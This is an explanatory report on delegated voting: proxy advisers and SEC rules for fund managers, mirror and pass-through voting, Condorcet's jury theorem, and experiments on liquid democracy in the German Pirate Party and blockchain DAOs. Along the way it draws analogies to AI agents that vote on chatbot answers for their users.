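Here X is what the proposal is worth to every shareholder. Y is something, such as how well a board oversees environmental risks, that matters only to investors with particular views, and β is how strongly the fund holds those views. Standard advice gives the fund a rough estimate of X. Custom advice estimates the whole sum, so a fund that does no research still votes roughly in line with its values.

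The fund then has less reason to research most proposals, because it no longer needs to find out about Y for itself. It may do more research on contentious proposals, however. When the custom recommendation differs from the standard one, the fund can tell that the proposal deserves a closer look, and it has time for this because it spends less time on routine items.

The records fit both predictions. Within the same fund family, funds with custom policies voted by hand less often than other funds, but their rate of manual voting rose more at contentious meetings than other funds' rate did. The data can't show what these funds would have done without custom advice, so it remains uncertain whether customising caused them to shift their attention to those meetings.

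A small group of funds bought ready-made policies, such as Glass Lewis's Catholic or public pension policy, instead of custom ones. They seldom voted more than 5–7% of their ballots by hand, even at contentious meetings. They held shares in about twice as many companies as other funds did, which made reading every ballot more expensive.

US regulators have considered banning pre-filled ballots and automatic submission to make investors do their own research. Hu and colleagues think a ban could backfire. It would make custom policies less useful, so more funds might fall back on the standard advice, and staff who had to review every routine item would have less time for the important ones. This argument is plausible but untested.

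Voting agents could use the same warning sign, asking the user to decide whenever the agent's personalised choice differed from its model default. Users who picked a ready-made profile might still hardly ever look, like the funds with ready-made policies.

### How a duty to vote carefully encouraged automatic voting

A fiduciary is someone who manages another person's affairs and must act in that person's interest. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 made US pension managers responsible for exercising voting rights as fiduciaries, according to *Proxy Advisors* (2026). In 1988 the Labor Department spelled out this duty in the Avon letter, which treated voting as part of managing a plan's shares. Managers therefore had to vote solely for the benefit of the plan's members.

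The SEC extended the idea in 2003 with Rule 206(4)-6, which covers investment advisers, the firms that manage money for funds and other clients. An investment adviser that votes for its clients must have written policies reasonably designed to ensure that it votes in their best interest. (The rest of this section calls these firms managers, to keep them apart from proxy advisers.)

Neither the letter nor the rule required managers to copy a proxy adviser. The 2003 rule did not require them to vote either, because it applied only if they had taken on voting authority. According to LexBlog, an earlier SEC release allowed a manager to skip a vote that would cost more than it was worth. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, recounted how managers nonetheless came to promise in their policies to vote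 on everything. A manager with a complete voting record could show that it had not neglected a client, and the cheapest way to complete the record was to buy recommendations.

Proxy advisers also offered legal protection. A manager that earns fees for running a company's pension plan may also have to vote on the pay of that company's executives, and clients might suspect it of voting to keep the business. SEC staff addressed such conflicts in no-action letters, in which they tell a firm that they won't recommend enforcement action if it acts as described. The staff indicated that managers could avoid conflicts by handing the decision to a proxy adviser. The SEC later withdrew the letters.

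Daly conceded that the SEC's past actions may have led managers to see proxy advice as "a de facto regulatory safe harbor", a practice that protects whoever follows it from legal trouble. He added that the SEC was too slow to step in when managers began outsourcing ordinary votes as well as conflicted ones. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on his agency, though it also supports its current effort to reduce the advisers' influence.

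Rose (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Paul Rose*, goes further and tells Congress that the advisers' dominance is a by-product of the 2003 rule rather than a natural result of demand. This is probably too strong, because a fund that owns 0.1% of a company has little reason to pay for its own research under any rule. But without a perceived duty to vote, many such funds might have skipped routine votes instead of buying an adviser's recommendations. An alignment process could create a similar incentive if it paid people only for rating every item, since handing the whole list to an agent would be the easiest way to get paid.

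Regulators have since changed course several times. In 2020 the SEC imposed new restrictions on proxy advisers and also addressed automatic voting by managers. It warned that clients might not know enough to give informed consent unless their manager disclosed the role of automatic voting (summarised in Mayer Brown, 2020). The SEC reversed most of the restrictions on advisers in 2022, and *Other People's Votes* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) describes the two sets of rules as entirely conflicting. In December 2025, Executive Order 14366 called for a review of the rules and guidance on proxy advisers, to consider revising or rescinding them.

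### The duties in force in December 2026

The SEC restated managers' duties in early December 2026, in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. A manager with voting authority owes its client a duty of care, so it must have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and vote in the client's best interest. It should investigate enough to make sure its votes don't rest on materially inaccurate or incomplete information.

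The manager also owes a duty of loyalty, so it must disclose all material facts about the relationship, including its conflicts of interest, and get the client's informed consent to those conflicts. If it hires a proxy adviser, it should review how the adviser handles its own conflicts. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said on 3 December that managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisers, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

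A manager and client can agree on a narrower role if the manager fully discloses the arrangement and the client gives informed consent. The new guidance applies this mainly to passive funds, such as index funds, which buy every share in a market index and compete on low fees. According to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026), the manager can decline to vote, vote only on certain matters such as mergers, or always abstain. Abstaining differs from not voting because the shares still count towards the quorum, the minimum attendance that makes a meeting valid.

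In mirror voting, the manager votes a fund's shares in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders vote theirs. In pass-through voting, the fund's investors state their preferences or choose a voting policy from a list, and the manager divides the fund's votes accordingly.

### What mirror voting does to the result

Suppose an index fund owns 20 of a company's 100 shares. The other shareholders cast 60 votes for a proposal and 20 against, and the fund's proxy adviser recommends voting against it.

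| What the fund does | For | Against | Shares present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not vote | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Abstains | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Mirrors the other shareholders | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Passes the vote to its investors, who split evenly | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Robo-votes with its adviser | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Mirroring leaves the percentages for and against unchanged. If the other shareholders cast F votes for and A against, a fund with I shares raises the totals to F × (1 + I/(F + A)) and A × (1 + I/(F + A)). Both totals grow by the same factor, so the other shareholders' choice always wins if the vote is decided by a simple majority of votes cast. In the example, each of their votes counts as 1.25 votes.

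The result can change when a rule also counts people who did not vote. Mergers, for instance, need approval from a set fraction of all the company's stock, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If the proposal above needed two-thirds of all shares, it would pass under mirroring, with 75 shares in favor, but fail if the fund abstained, with only 60 in favor.

Atkinson and Macey (2026), in *Mirroring the Market*, describe an extreme case in which an index fund owns 50 of 100 shares and 50 active investors own one each. Only one of those investors votes, in favour. The fund copies that 100% approval with all its shares, so the meeting has a quorum and the proposal passes with 51 votes. Atkinson and Macey still favour mirroring, but they want funds to adjust it to each voting rule and sometimes hold back shares so that other investors' absences still have an effect.

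Such cases seem to be rare. *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026) recalculated about 645,000 votes from 2005 to 2025. In the June version, mirroring by index funds would have changed only 12 outcomes, whereas full abstention would have changed 1,996. Low turnout hardly affected the results, according to Hu, Bishop and Partnoy's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

These figures depend on the method, however. The paper's newer abstract estimates that mirroring would change under half a percent of outcomes, "and potentially much less". Half a percent of the June sample would be more than 3,000 outcomes. The estimated share of meetings that would lack a quorum without index funds also fell, from about one in ten in June to the 3% that the SEC cites from a September version. Mirroring is still the least disruptive of the rules compared in the paper, and that ranking is more reliable than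 the exact numbers.

The recalculation also assumes that everyone else would have voted as before. In *House of Mirrors*, Lund and Talley (2026) argue that mirroring can change how other shareholders behave. For example, if an investor's votes count for 25% more, buying a stake to influence a company becomes more attractive.

A developer could mirror absent users in the same way, by filling in their preference votes in the same proportions as the votes cast. If 60 users preferred one answer, 20 preferred the other and 20 didn't vote, mirroring would make the split 75 to 25. The best-fitting difference between the two answers' reward scores would stay the same, since ln(60/20) equals ln(75/25). But the mirrored votes would give that pair more weight in training, relative to other pairs, without adding any information about what the absent users wanted.

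### Pass-through voting and Exxon's standing instruction

With pass-through voting, fund managers come closer to asking investors what they want. Almazora reports that the number of fund investors taking part in Vanguard's programme grew from 82,000 to 507,000 in a year. Weighted by assets, 38% of the choices went to a policy that follows company boards, 28% to Vanguard's own policy and only 1% to mirror voting. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy report that BlackRock has enrolled less than 5% of the individual investors it has invited.

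Individual investors in these programmes usually choose a policy once from a short menu rather than study each proposal, and the manager applies that policy at later meetings. The large proxy advisers developed most of these policies, so pass-through voting can represent a wider range of values and still leave many votes dependent on the same few firms.

A standing instruction is a similar arrangement for people who own shares directly. The owner commits in advance to a rule, such as voting the same way as a chosen investor. In September 2025, SEC staff gave no-action relief to such a programme for ExxonMobil's individual shareholders. Its only option is to vote as Exxon's board recommends.

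Mirror voting casts the shares of people who don't take part the way other shareholders vote, while Exxon's instruction casts them the way the board recommends, even when the vote is on the directors' own seats or on a proposal the board opposes. In the June version of *Mirror Voting*, a rule that cast retail shares with management by default would have changed 1,439 outcomes, compared with 12 for mirror voting by index funds. Exxon's programme should have a much smaller effect than that default rule, because it covers one company and only the shareholders who sign up.

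A voting agent could create the same conflict of interest. If an AI developer supplied the agent and also ran the vote, an agent that fell back on its model's default would let the developer's current model influence the vote on how to train the next one. A user who had ticked a box months earlier to allow automatic voting might never find out.

### The duties a consumer's agent does not have

The duties the SEC imposes apply to managers who vote clients' shares, so they don't cover an agent that rates a chatbot's answers for its user. Some of these duties have partial substitutes. Companies obtain consent through their terms of service, although few people read the terms closely enough for that consent to be informed. Consumer protection law may also apply to a company that lies about whose interests its agent serves, which would cover part of the duty of loyalty.

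A fund manager's duty to investigate has no real counterpart for AI agents that vote for their users. The manager should make sure that its vote on executive pay doesn't rest on a wrong salary figure. There are proposals to place similar duties on AI agents, but the maker of a consumer's agent has no equivalent duty to make sure that the agent checks the dose before it rates an answer about a drug, or that it understands what its user wants from a chatbot before it starts voting.

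## Experiments and theory on delegated votes

An investor who follows ISS's voting advice and a user who lets an AI agent vote for them both hand a decision to something that may know more than they do. Whether the group then decides better depends on how many independent judgements it loses. The mathematics of this trade-off goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

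### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose n people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each of them is right with probability p, which is above one half, and votes for the answer they believe. Their mistakes are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the odds that another is. For an odd number of voters, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

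where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Condorcet's theorem is that P approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The voters don't have to be equally good. As Revel, Halpern and colleagues explain in *Liquid Democracy in Practice*, an average above one half is enough in a large group. If the average is below one half, the result flips, and a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

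Take 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time. They could all vote, or they could hand their votes to experts who are each right 80% of the time:

| Who decides | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 101 voters, each right 60% of the time | about 98% |
| One expert, right 80% of the time | 80% |
| Three such experts, sharing the votes evenly | 89.6% |
| Eleven such experts, sharing the votes evenly | 98.8% |

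Each expert is much more accurate than any one voter in the crowd, yet it takes about nine experts to match the crowd as a whole. But if the 101 voters were each right only 52% of the time, their majority would be right about 66% of the time, and they would do better to follow a single expert.

### Votes that share a cause

Real voters read the same news and consult the same sources, so their mistakes are rarely independent. The earlier formula for what correlated votes are worth comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to stray from its expected value. If each of n votes has variance s² and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance

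(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

An average of m independent votes has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.1, 10,000 votes are equivalent to about ten independent votes, hardly more than the 1,000 votes in the earlier example were, because m cannot exceed 1/r. If r were 0.01, the 10,000 votes would be equivalent to about 99 independent votes.

The formula assumes that all the votes are equally variable and equally correlated. If the correlations differ, r can be their average over all pairs. It's more important that r measures the correlation between voters' errors, not how often they agree. Two voters who make independent errors and are each right 90% of the time still agree on 82% of questions, because both are usually right.

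The formula also measures how precise an average is, not how often a majority is right. Ten independent voters who are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority decision about 73% of the time, if a coin flip settles ties. But 10,000 voters with r = 0.1 can be right much more or much less often than that, depending on the source of the correlation.

Suppose that one time in ten, all 10,000 voters copy a single person who is right 60% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. Their majority is right about 96% of the time. Suppose instead that they all read the same report before voting. Half the time the report is sound and each voter is right with probability 75.5%, and half the time it is misleading and each is right with probability 44.5%. The average accuracy is still 60% and the correlation is still 0.1, but the majority is wrong whenever the report is misleading,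 so it is right only half the time. A measured correlation between voting agents would therefore suggest that information has been lost, but working out how much this harms the majority's accuracy would require knowing what the agents share.

### How much delegation theory recommends

Delegation in liquid democracy is meant to move votes towards people who know more. *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting* (Campbell, Casella and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people delegate well. The same five economists revised the study in June 2026, and it is now titled *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022).

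Their model has a few publicly known experts, all equally accurate. Everyone else knows their own accuracy, which is between a coin flip and the experts' level. A delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert. All the voters want the group to be right, and they can't talk to one another.

In this setting, any finite group with at least two non-experts has an equilibrium with delegation in which the group is right more often than if everyone votes. An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody could improve on by changing only their own. Because everyone has the same goal, the choices that serve the group best must form an equilibrium. Universal voting isn't one, since a voter whose information is barely better than a coin flip would help the group by giving their vote to an expert. The best equilibrium must therefore include some delegation. The same guarantee doesn't hold for abstention,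 which in some groups can't improve on universal voting.

The possible gains are small, however. In the experiment, experts were right 70% of the time and the others' accuracy was spread evenly between 50% and 70%. Theory predicts these chances of a correct decision:

| Arrangement | 5 voters, 1 expert | 15 voters, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best use of delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
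| Best use of abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Only the experts decide | 70.0% | 78.4% |

To get the gain from delegation, only about 22% of the non-experts should delegate in the small group and 16% in the larger one. Campbell and colleagues point out that a voter in the group of 15 who is right only 55% of the time should not delegate to experts who are right 70% of the time.

Although the expert is the better judge, the expert already votes, so delegating counts their judgement twice and removes a separate judgement that might have corrected it. Delegation would be the right choice if the group consisted of only the voter and the expert, but with 14 other people, the voter's own weak evidence is worth more than a second copy of the expert's.

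### What people did in the laboratory

The first experiment had 300 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, who took part over Zoom. In each round a computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box. Every participant received a message naming a colour, and learned the probability that the message was correct and whether they were an expert for that round. Experts had to vote. Non-experts could vote or delegate in some sessions, and vote or abstain in the others. Each person played 40 rounds. Whenever they delegated or abstained, half of the participants also had to say how they would have voted.

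People delegated 2 to 3.5 times as often as theory recommends, but abstained about as often as it recommends. Even participants whose own message was at least 65% reliable delegated 37% of the time in the groups of five, whereas similar participants abstained only 9% of the time.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. Voting that allowed delegation was less accurate than universal voting in three of four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This is partly because the two methods produced the same result in more than 70% of decisions.

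Mooers and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the methods disagreed. The real sessions had too few of these, so they simulated 100,000 repeats of the experiment by randomly drawing participants, with all their recorded choices, and putting them into new groups. Universal voting was right more often than delegation in 70% of the repeats with groups of five and 67% with groups of 15. It was right more often than abstention in only 44% and 31%, respectively.

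These percentages show how often universal voting won, and the margin was modest. In the groups of five, universal voting was most commonly right in 54% of the disagreements and delegation in 46%. Since the methods disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, delegation lowered overall accuracy by roughly two percentage points. Resampling the same 300 people adds no evidence beyond their original choices, and 70% is well below the level that researchers usually treat as convincing. The excess delegation is well established, but it only probably did harm in this experiment.

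### A second test with moving dots

Stating the odds as numbers might have pushed people towards delegation, because 55% is obviously worse than 70%. The second experiment avoided this by using a visual task. It recruited 550 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each of them 300 moving dots for one second. Between 3% and 5% of the dots moved together to the left or right, and the rest moved randomly. Participants judged the shared direction, then chose between voting and one alternative, which was delegating or abstaining depending on their group.

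The experts were the most accurate 20% of each group over the previous 40 tasks. Nobody knew exactly how accurate they or the experts were. In the easier version, experts were right 63% of the time and the others 58%.

Participants delegated about half the time, compared with between a quarter and a third of the time for abstention. Universal voting beat delegation in 87% of simulated repeats with groups of five, 97% with groups of 15 and 95% with groups of 125. Universal voting performed about as well as abstention. This is stronger evidence against delegation than the laboratory results, although the result for groups of 125 rests on one real group for each voting rule. The task had no theoretical optimum, so the experiment can't show how much delegation would have been too much.

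Participants overrated the experts, guessing that they were right 71% of the time in the easier version. They guessed their own accuracy at 58%, close to the true average of 59%. People delegated more than they abstained, and this difference remained after the researchers accounted for these beliefs, so overrating the experts doesn't explain it.

Mooers and colleagues suspect that people deciding whether to delegate think only about themselves and the expert, and forget that others are delegating too. They suggest that people deciding whether to abstain think instead about who will be left to vote. The conjecture fits the laboratory results, where learning how many others had delegated in the previous round made almost no difference to what people did next.

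Someone choosing a voting agent would face the same comparison. They might reasonably conclude that the agent has read more than they have, without seeing how many other people had concluded the same about the same model. The experiments also suggest that abstention is a better comparison for an agent's vote than the usual one, because most people who would use an agent in an alignment process wouldn't otherwise vote. In both experiments, groups whose less certain members abstained did better than groups whose members delegated.

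The experiments left out the effort of voting, although in practice people delegate mainly to avoid it. The economists also extended their model to let voters pay for better information. Delegating saves voters that cost, but it can leave the group worse off because fewer voters pay for information, much as proxy advice can lead investors to do less of their own research.

### The case against liquid democracy

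Theorists have argued about whether such losses are a basic flaw of liquid democracy or arise only in unusual groups. Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia published the best-known negative result in 2018. Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*.

In the model, voters belong to a social network and can delegate only to people they know who are more likely to be right. Votes can pass along a chain, so if Ann delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla casts all three votes. Each voter's choice follows a local rule, meaning it depends only on the voter's own acquaintances.

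Kahng and colleagues proved that no local delegation rule can guarantee two modest properties at once. The first, "do no harm", means that in large groups delegation never lowers the chance of a correct decision by more than a negligible amount. The second, "positive gain", means that delegation makes the group more accurate in at least some cases.

Delegation can make a group less accurate even when every voter delegates to someone better informed. Suppose 1,000 people are each right 60% of the time, and all of them know the same person, who is right 70% of the time. If everyone votes, the majority is almost certainly right, but if they all delegate to that person, the group is right only 70% of the time. A voter who can see only their own acquaintances can't tell how many others have delegated to the same person, and a rule cautious enough to prevent this concentration of votes would also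 prevent delegations that help elsewhere.

Ioannis Caragiannis and Evi Micha strengthened the criticism in 2019 by constructing groups in which both direct voting and delegation under a local rule almost always produce the wrong answer, while a single dictator would be right a fixed share of the time. They also showed that delegating to someone better informed isn't always the best choice for the group. Even a central planner who knew how accurate everyone was would have no efficient way, in general, to find the best delegations, even approximately.

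Kahng and colleagues did find a solution, which *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy* (2022) describes as a centralised mechanism that caps any delegate's voting power. In the proof, the cap must grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters, a quantity that is below four for a million voters. The proof concerns ever larger electorates, so it doesn't establish a specific cap, but the guarantee doesn't allow delegates with thousands of votes.

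### Conditions under which delegation helps

Procaccia and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a later paper, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), which is a preprint of the 2025 study. They replaced the social network with a random process in which anyone may delegate to anyone else, then looked for conditions that would make delegation safe.

Let pᵢ be the probability that voter i is right, and let wᵢ be the number of votes that voter i casts after all the delegations, which is zero for someone who has delegated. In a large electorate of n people, delegation does no harm if, almost always,

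max wᵢ / n → 0

and

Σ wᵢpᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≥ 2αn, for some fixed α > 0

The first condition requires the most powerful delegate's share of the votes to shrink towards zero as the electorate grows. The second requires delegation to raise the expected number of correct votes by a fixed share of the electorate. If α were 0.01, for example, 1,000 voters would need at least 20 more correct votes on average. Like Condorcet's theorem, the result also requires the delegates' errors to be independent.

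Delegation can greatly improve a large group's decisions when its voters start out slightly less accurate than a coin flip. If delegation raises their average accuracy from 48% to 52%, the group goes from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right, provided that the votes remain well spread.

Halpern and colleagues proved that three patterns of behaviour meet these conditions. In the first, people who delegate always choose someone more competent, at random from all who qualify. In the second, they choose completely at random, but less competent people delegate more often. In the third, they tend to choose more competent delegates. In the second and third patterns, the largest number of votes anyone holds grows only with the logarithm of the number of voters, so squaring the number of voters roughly doubles that maximum.

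The positive and negative theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how people delegate. Kahng and colleagues allowed any network, including one in which everybody delegates to the same person. The later model spreads delegations over the whole population, and in its most general version nobody can be vastly more attractive as a delegate than anyone else. The dispute is therefore about which assumptions are more realistic.

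Voting agents seem closer to the unfavourable case. Suppose that four AI models run all the agents in a country and that agents on the same model make the same mistakes. Each model then effectively casts about a quarter of the votes, whether there are 1,000 users or 100 million, so the largest share doesn't shrink as the number of users grows. Agents that differ more from each other would do less damage, but how much they differ has to be measured and can't be inferred from the number of people who have one.

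### Evidence from groups who know each other

Revel and colleagues also tested their assumptions on 101 people in six groups with real social ties, including a sports team, a research group and university classes. The tasks included recognising landmarks, explaining English idioms and predicting sports results. Before seeing the questions for each task, participants chose whether to answer them themselves or delegate the whole task to someone in their group. They later answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare delegation with direct voting.

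People delegated 28% of the time. Those who delegated were about 8 percentage points less accurate than those who didn't, and delegates were about 6 points more accurate than the people who chose them. Only about 1% of delegates received five or more votes besides their own. Some participants said in interviews that they never delegated because they wanted a part in the decision, even if they knew little.

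| Group | Direct voting | With delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Research group (11 people) | 68.2% | 71.3% |
| Mixed university class (12) | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| Graduate class (32) | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Sports team (14) | 74.0% | 74.8% |
| Financial association (17) | 69.4% | 72.9% |
| Employees, students and faculty (15) | 67.8% | 70.3% |

In the table, delegation raised the share of correct votes in every group, by about 2 points on average. But the table doesn't show how often each group's majority was correct. Delegating to better judges should raise the share of correct votes even when it makes the majority less likely to be correct. In the example of the 101 voters and the single expert, the expected share of correct votes rises from 60% to 80% while the chance of a correct decision falls from 98% to 80%. The results are good evidence that people can find more competent delegates among their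 acquaintances, but they don't show that the groups decided better. Revel and colleagues also say that the comparison has too few participants to be reliable.

The larger study by Berinsky and colleagues covered 168 people in six experiments. Participants delegated almost half the time, again more often when they were less competent. Votes usually stayed well spread. As a rule of thumb, the number of people who together controlled half the votes was about the square root of the group's size, or seven people in a group of 50. In one experiment, though, one participant received more than half the votes. Mooers and colleagues note that delegation didn't significantly raise the share of correct answers in that study either.

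The results of the two sets of experiments differ less than their conclusions. People delegated often in both. Acquaintances trusted different delegates, which kept power from becoming concentrated, while participants in the economists' experiments could delegate only to a small set of labelled experts. An app store that ranked voting agents by accuracy would be more like the economists' experiments. Users would have better information about each agent but would also be more likely to choose the same one.

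### Delegates who are wrong at the same time

Berinsky and colleagues concede that assuming independent votes is unrealistic. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*. In their model, a public report or announcement appears after people choose delegates but before the delegates vote, making some delegates more reliable and others less so. This could happen in a blockchain organisation if members delegated before the release of a security audit.

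Delegating to whoever is more accurate on average can provably make the group less accurate. In one example, 8,000 of 10,000 voters are right 55% of the time whatever the news. The other 2,000 follow the news closely and are right 95% of the time when it is sound and 40% of the time when it is misleading. The two cases are equally likely.

If everyone votes, the steady voters keep the group accurate. Even when the report misleads, about 52% of votes are correct, which is enough for a majority of 10,000 voters to be right almost every time. If each steady voter instead delegates to a news-follower, whose average accuracy of 67.5% is clearly higher, and the delegations are spread evenly, every delegate holds five votes. The group is still right when the report is sound, but about 60% of the votes are wrong when it misleads. The group's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 50%, although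 no delegate has gained much power.

A cap on votes per delegate would not have prevented this failure. Gilbert and colleagues propose that people delegate only to someone who is better than they are by a clear margin under either kind of news. The rule preserves the earlier guarantees, but it may permit very little delegation when the ranking of voters changes with the news. It also requires people to know who is reliable in each situation, which the model assumes they do.

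A web page that many voting agents consult before rating an answer could be the equivalent of the public report. A developer who tested an agent only on ordinary questions would learn its average accuracy. The developer would also need to test it with misleading sources to find out whether many people could safely follow it.

### When no answer is correct

All these results depend on there being a correct answer that every voter wants the group to find. Some preference votes have one, such as a vote on which response gives the right dose of a drug. A vote between a warm and a brisk response has no correct answer apart from what people want. The jury theorem doesn't apply directly to such a vote, since a minority that prefers brisk responses isn't mistaken.

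In these cases, delegation can make the vote less representative without changing the winner. Suppose, as before, that 100 people split 60 to 40 between a blunt answer and one with caveats. If each user's agent votes faithfully 80% of the time and its errors are independent of other agents' errors, the expected result is 56 to 44. Adding users would make the split more predictable but would not restore it to 60 to 40, because the larger group's agents make more errors in total. Although independent errors cancel out when a crowd is looking for one right answer, here they make opinion look more evenly divided than it is.

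Shared errors can distort the result much more. Suppose half of the users on each side have agents with no information about their taste, so those agents vote for the model's default. With the users' preferences unchanged, the vote is 80 to 20 if the default is blunt answers, and 30 to 70 if it is answers with caveats, in which case the smaller group wins.

*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) applies this standard to delegation. It starts from a vote on local projects in the Swiss town of Aarau, in which nobody delegated, and treats the full electorate's result as the one delegation should recover. This requires no view about which projects were best. When half of the voters abstain in the paper's simulation, a free clothes exchange and a boule project lose their funding to two other projects. The abstainers had given the first two projects 64% of their points, but had given their replacements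 only 26%.

Abstention has different drawbacks when voters want different things than it does on factual questions. Mooers and colleagues briefly consider voters who may want opposite things, in a group where everyone knows the expert's aim but not the other voters' aims. In their three-voter example, systems with delegation and with abstention are equally good on average. But a voter who disagrees with the expert prefers the system with abstention, because voters who agree with the expert then tend to abstain instead of giving the expert extra votes, which leaves the voter who disagrees some influence. A blank ballot also does less harm than a delegated one when a user's agent follows a default the user dislikes. The blank ballot takes one vote from the user's side, while a ballot cast the wrong way also adds one to the other side, moving the margin by two.

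## Delegated voting on party platforms and in blockchain organisations

The experiments on delegation lasted minutes or hours, and little depended on their results. Germany's Pirate Party and several blockchain projects have run delegated votes for years, with party policy or large sums of money at stake. Their records show who ends up with the votes when people can delegate to anyone, and what those delegates do.

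### Super-voters in the German Pirate Party

The Pirate Party grew out of campaigns to reform copyright law. In May 2010 it adopted LiquidFeedback, a free program for liquid democracy, so that members could propose policies and vote on them online. The party used the results to learn what its members thought and to help write its programme. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 registered users, 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals, and 14,964 delegations.

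Delegation was transitive, so votes could pass along a chain, as in the earlier example where Carla cast Ann's and Ben's votes as well as her own. If Ann takes her vote back, Carla has two left, and if Ben stops delegating, she has only her own. Members could delegate their votes on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue. The software had to detect loops, in which nobody would cast the delegated votes. All votes were public under pseudonyms, so members could check how their delegates voted.

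Most members received no delegations, while a few "super-voters" collected many. Only 38 people ever held more than 100 delegations. The inequality grew over the three years. Mutual delegation became rarer, and more delegations went to popular figures who did not delegate back.

Members seem to have chosen delegates more for being active than for sharing their views. The median delegate voted 64 times, compared with 8 for voters overall. Before the delegation, delegates and the people who chose them had agreed on 61% of the proposals both had voted on, while two randomly chosen voters agreed on 51%. If the 61% rate held afterwards, about two in five delegated votes went against what the member would have chosen. The true figure may be lower, since people probably delegate most readily when they have no firm view.

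### Measuring the power of a delegate

The number of votes someone holds can be a poor guide to their power. Suppose three delegates hold 5, 4 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 6 of the 10 to pass. The delegate with 4 votes has no more power than the delegate with 1, because either can pass a proposal only with the largest delegate's support.

Power indices put a number on this. The Banzhaf index looks at every combination of yes voters that includes a given delegate, and counts how often the proposal would fail if that delegate left:

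Banzhaf power of i = (winning combinations that need i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Here n is the number of voters, and researchers usually rescale the results to add up to 100%. The Shapley index instead measures how often each voter casts the deciding vote when voters join the yes side one at a time, across all possible orders.

| Votes held | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 60% | 67% |
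| 4 | 40% | 20% | 17% |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 17% |

Both indices underestimated the power of the Pirate Party's super-voters. The indices treat yes and no votes as equally likely, but members approved about 71% of proposals. Because a proposal typically needed two-thirds of the vote, results often fell close to the threshold, where a large delegate could decide them. Kling and colleagues built a version of the Shapley index that uses the members' real approval rates. It better predicted the average power of large delegates, but only slightly improved predictions of who could decide a particular vote.

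### Whether super-voters overrode the members

Kling and colleagues also measured power directly from the voting records. A delegate had potential power over a proposal if it would pass with their support and fail without it. They exercised that power if the result would have been different had they not voted. Potential power rose roughly in line with the number of votes held, but exercised power rose much more slowly. On average, delegates who could decide a vote reversed the result only about a third of the time.

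The researchers conclude that super-voters used their power wisely. A delegate who tossed a coin in these decisive cases would have reversed half of the results, so the super-voters showed moderate restraint.

Without any delegated votes, 84.9% of results would have been the same. This comparison can't show how the members would have voted themselves, so it doesn't measure how well their delegates represented them.

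Members approved about 80% of proposals when they were new to the platform but fewer than half once they had voted many times. When the researchers added the votes that delegates cast for these members, approval stayed near 70%. They describe this as stabilising, because otherwise hardly any proposal would have reached the threshold. It could also mean that delegates approved proposals that the members they represented would have rejected.

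Kling and colleagues suggest that super-voters held back because members had chosen responsible people, could see how they voted, and could take their votes back at any time. These explanations are plausible but untested, and the researchers warn that the restraint might not last. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), which reviews the same data, argues that there is still a case for spreading power more evenly even if super-voters act responsibly. After a party congress in 2011, members argued over whether the system was democratic, and many stopped using it.

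A voting agent that rated chatbot answers in private would face little of this social pressure. Its user could still switch it off, but only after noticing that something was wrong.

### Delegation in 18 blockchain organisations

Members of a DAO hold tokens that resemble company shares, and each token usually carries one vote. Programs on the blockchain count the votes and can carry out the result automatically, for instance by paying money from the DAO's treasury. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, explains that in some DAOs holders must name a delegate before they can vote, though they may name themselves.

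Hall and Miyazaki's *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* covers 18 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals between 2021 and 2023. On average, holders had delegated only about 17% of voting tokens to someone else, and these tokens were concentrated among the most popular delegates. Delegates took part in 33% of votes on average, according to Hall's summary of the same title. That average includes anyone who had received tokens from at least one other address, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of delegated tokens went unused.

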